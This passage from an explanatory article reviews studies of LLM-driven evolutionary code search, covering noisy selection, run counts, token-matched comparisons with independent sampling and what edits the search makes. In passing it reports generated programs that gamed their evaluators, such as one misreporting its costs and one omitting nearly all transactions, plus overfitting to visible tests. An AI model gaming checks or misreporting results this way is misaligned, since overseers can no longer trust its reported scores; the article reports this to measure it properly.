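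Restricting the formulation also limited the results. When the researchers capped the circles' radius at 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514, and when they allowed the functions in Erdős's problem only ten steps, all three stopped at 0.3824. On problems like these, even a crude search reaches the limit set by the formulation. The spheres are different, because none of the $20 methods came near the number already known to be possible.

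### The best of many noisy scores

A packing's score is the same every time it is measured, but running times and a language model's accuracy vary from one test to the next, so choosing the best of many such scores partly selects for luck.

Suppose two programs both have a true accuracy of 50%, but any single test gives 45% or 55% with equal probability. The better of the two scores is 45% only if both tests come out low, which happens a quarter of the time. On average the winner therefore scores

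$$\tfrac34\times 55\% + \tfrac14\times 45\% = 52.5\%$$

although neither program is better than 50%. With ten such programs the winner almost always scores 55%. A fresh test of the winner will give 50% on average, and the apparent gain disappears.

Gideoni and colleagues found this effect in searches for agent scaffolds, which are programs that combine several language-model calls to answer one question. The searches tested each scaffold three times on the 30 questions of a 2024 mathematics competition, and the researchers then tested the winners on the 2025 questions. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for every search method. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but a hand-made scaffold that calls the model five or ten times and takes the most common answer lost only about 5 points.

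Selection could explain most of the difference. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it takes about 60 attempts per question to reduce the standard deviation of the measured accuracy to 0.5 points. With three attempts, the standard deviation would be about $0.5\times\sqrt{60/3}\approx 2.2$ points. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good scaffolds typically scores 2.25 standard deviations above the average, so it would look about 5 points better than it is.

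When the researchers retested the winning scaffolds ten times, the accuracies on the 2024 questions were also lower than those recorded during the searches. ShinkaEvolve's scaffold and the one from independent sampling performed indistinguishably, and on the 2025 questions both did worse than the simple majority vote. Retesting the most promising fifth of the candidates before choosing a winner helped independent sampling find a better scaffold, but it only matched a majority vote over ten answers, which can be written without a search.

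Google DeepMind had a similar experience with AlphaEvolve itself. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used it to improve a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs. The error it was minimising fell sharply early on, but Kramár and colleagues believe much of this drop was luck, because the same design's performance varies with the random numbers used to start training. The gain on test data was smaller than the optimised score had suggested, though this could be partly because the test data included kinds of text that the search hadn't used, such as very long prompts.

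AlphaEvolve's search still closed about half of the gap between the starting design and the best probe the researchers thought possible, cutting the test error from 3.53% to 2.53%. Two designs the researchers had made by hand reached 2.50% and 2.64%, which are not statistically different from AlphaEvolve's result. The researchers didn't compare AlphaEvolve with plain sampling, so the experiment can't show whether evolution was responsible for the gain.

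### One run or forty

The best result also depends on how many times someone runs the search. In their September study at IBM Research, Oved and colleagues ran OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 rounds per run. From these records they could calculate the expected best score for any smaller number of runs or rounds.

On two of the five tasks, the system that led after one run no longer led after 40. Cloudcast scores are in thousandths, and higher is better in every column.

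| System | Cloudcast, one run | Cloudcast, best of 40 | 11 points in a triangle, one run | 11 points, best of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 | 0.0296 | 0.0352 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 | 0.0293 | 0.0339 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 | 0.0304 | 0.0350 |

EvoX ranks last on Cloudcast after one run and first after 40. A researcher who ran each system once, as most studies do, would recommend AdaEvolve. But the figure for 40 runs is the score of the best program from any of them, so a single lucky run can decide the order. In their October paper, Oved and colleagues found that EvoX's top Cloudcast program had misreported its costs. If the September figures include that program, the reversal is partly false. The reversal on the triangle problem is more trustworthy because the evaluator checks the points itself, but EvoX's final lead there is less than 1%.

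The best way to divide a budget also varied. On PRISM, a task about placing language models on processors, EvoX did best with four long runs when given a tenth of the full budget, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 short ones. With the full budget, EvoX did best with 32 runs of only 60 rounds each. Oved and colleagues cite AdaEvolve on transaction scheduling as another case in which long runs wasted money, since its score peaked after 40 rounds. That example is unreliable because the peak came from the program that left out nearly all the transactions.

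Circle packing shows why announcements should report the number of runs. EvoX runs averaged 2.6141, well below the pre-AlphaEvolve record of 2.634. The best of 40 runs reached 2.6360, slightly above AlphaEvolve's own result. The score has no noise, so the better packing is real, but a reader who sees only that result would greatly overestimate what one run is likely to achieve.

### Equal numbers of tokens

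Researchers who compare evolution with independent sampling usually give both the same number of programs. In October Oved and colleagues pointed out that this favours evolution, because its prompts contain earlier programs and so use more tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. They measured 16,000 to 39,000 tokens per new program for evolutionary search, depending on the system and task, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. Sampling should therefore get about six times as many attempts.

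The table gives the best score from evolution divided by the best score from sampling with the same token budget, excluding programs that exploited the evaluator. Each range covers the three systems.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 points in a triangle | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | not tested |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | not tested |
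| Cloudcast | 0.99–1.05 | not tested | 1.53–1.59 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 | not tested | 1.15–1.25 |
| PRISM | 1.00 | not tested | 1.06–1.15 |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution won by more than 5% in only 3 of 15 comparisons, and it narrowly lost one. Oved and colleagues conclude that the margin in favour of evolution is often an accounting artefact, but their figures support a weaker claim. Comparing the methods at equal tokens instead of equal numbers of programs lowered evolution's average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07, and 11 of the 15 comparisons were already within 5% before this correction. Removing the incomplete schedules had a far larger effect on AdaEvolve's ratio for transaction scheduling.

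A ratio also makes some important differences look small. In circle packing, if evolution reaches 2.636, a ratio of 1.04 means that independent sampling reaches only about 2.53, far below the old record. Setting a new record would then require evolution or a different model or prompt, since independent sampling reached 2.632 in Gideoni and colleagues' experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Oved and colleagues describe their margins as lower bounds. They had only 8,000 independent samples per task, so they could use only about the first fifth of each evolutionary run, and scores were still rising at that point. Doubling the number of samples no longer improved the circle-packing result, but it still added 3.6% on Cloudcast, so sampling hadn't reached its limit on every task.

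With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution beat simpler sampling by an average of 30% on the three systems tasks where it had barely helped GPT-5 mini. This is a further reason not to generalise from one model.

### What the search changes in the code

A final score doesn't show how the search reached it. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined the full records of 121 runs, each lasting 100 rounds, across four open systems, five language models and 16 tasks.

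Few of those rounds contributed to the result. A typical winning program was six edits away from the starting program on the mathematical tasks and four on the programming tasks. The rest of the budget was spent on branches that did not produce the winning program. About 30% of the lines that the models added were identical to lines they had deleted from the same branch, typically five rounds earlier, and this share grew during nearly every run.

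A language model sorted the edits into nine types. The most common was changing a number in the code. Structural changes, such as a new algorithm, were rarer but more likely to raise the score. Calling an outside software library had the largest effect, with odds of improvement 3.6 times as high. However, that figure comes from 104 edits, in the one category where the model's labels agreed poorly with a human's.

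If a search mostly adjusts numbers, a standard optimiser might do that more efficiently. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs, had a language model mark the adjustable numbers, and gave an optimiser 24 attempts to improve them. It raised the score of 22 programs. For 15 of the programs, they also compared the tuned score with the run's final best score, and 13 matched or exceeded it. In the most extreme case, a run had ended at 0.521 after 100 rounds, and tuning one of its earlier programs gave 0.886. Tuning could therefore have largely replaced the later rounds of these runs. The experiment doesn't show that it could have replaced the earlier rounds, because the optimiser started from programs that the search had written.

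The improvements were partly repeatable. Pelleriti and colleagues chose 36 programs that had set a new best score and sent the model the prompt that had produced each one ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but a typical new program reached 76% of the original score.

For the programming tasks, they also rescored the winners from 30 combinations of system and problem on the contest's private test set. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both made changes that raised the visible score, but OpenEvolve's changes raised its private rating by 1,606 points while ShinkaEvolve's lowered its rating by 1,610.

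### The case for evolution

The clearest evidence for evolution comes from the problem of placing 11 points in a triangle. The comparison matched tokens, used 40 runs for each of three systems, and found similar margins with two language models. Oved and colleagues explain that editing a good program keeps improving it on this task, whereas on the other tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good.

Gideoni and colleagues' table fits that explanation. On what appears to be the same problem, conditioned sampling reached 0.0365 and independent sampling only 0.0334. But conditioned sampling doesn't pick programs by their scores, so the benefit may come from letting the model revise working programs, and picking the best ones may add little. ShinkaEvolve does pick by score, and its one run ended at 0.0356. The choice of model probably matters too, because IBM's best result from 120 evolutionary runs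 with GPT-5 mini was 0.0352.

Another controlled comparison comes from mobile networks. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, evolved short programs that divide a radio cell's capacity among several services as reception changes. They compared evolution with independent prompting, using the same model, task description and evaluator. Each method had ten runs of 64 programs. The researchers then tested the winners on 200 simulated reception patterns that neither method had seen:

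| Method | Average score on new patterns | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent prompting | 0.158 | 0.160 |
| Evolution from scratch | 0.327 | 0.192 |
| Hand-written rule | 0.613 | not applicable |
| Evolution starting from that rule | 0.677 | 0.045 |

Evolution scored twice as high as prompting, a difference of 0.169. With ten runs each, that is about 2.1 times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out. In an earlier, simpler version of the task, the evolved program beat a fixed division of the capacity, while none of 144 independently written programs did.

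The comparison matched the number of programs rather than tokens. IBM's measurements suggest that with equal tokens, independent prompting might have had several times as many attempts. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari report that prompting gained little after its first few programs, so extra attempts might not have been enough to match evolutionary search. Also, only the evolutionary prompts included a summary of how the earlier program had failed, and that feedback could account for some of the difference.

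The expert's hand-written rule beat evolution from scratch by a wide margin. The rule had an advantage because it contained the formula linking signal quality to data rate, which the model's task description left out. When evolution started from the rule, it added 0.064 to the score, but most of the result still came from the expert's work.

The choice of starting program also made a large difference. A 40-line program with a fitness score of 0.204 evolved to an average of 0.564, while a 134-line program that started higher, at 0.297, reached only 0.394. The researchers read one poorly performing evolved program and found that it overestimated the achievable data rate fivefold. They replaced 11.8 with 2.19 in one line, which raised the program's fitness score from 0.32 to 0.73, above the average of 0.68 that evolution reached from its best starting program. However, they knew the correct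 rate from the simulator, whereas the search could only estimate it from fitness scores.
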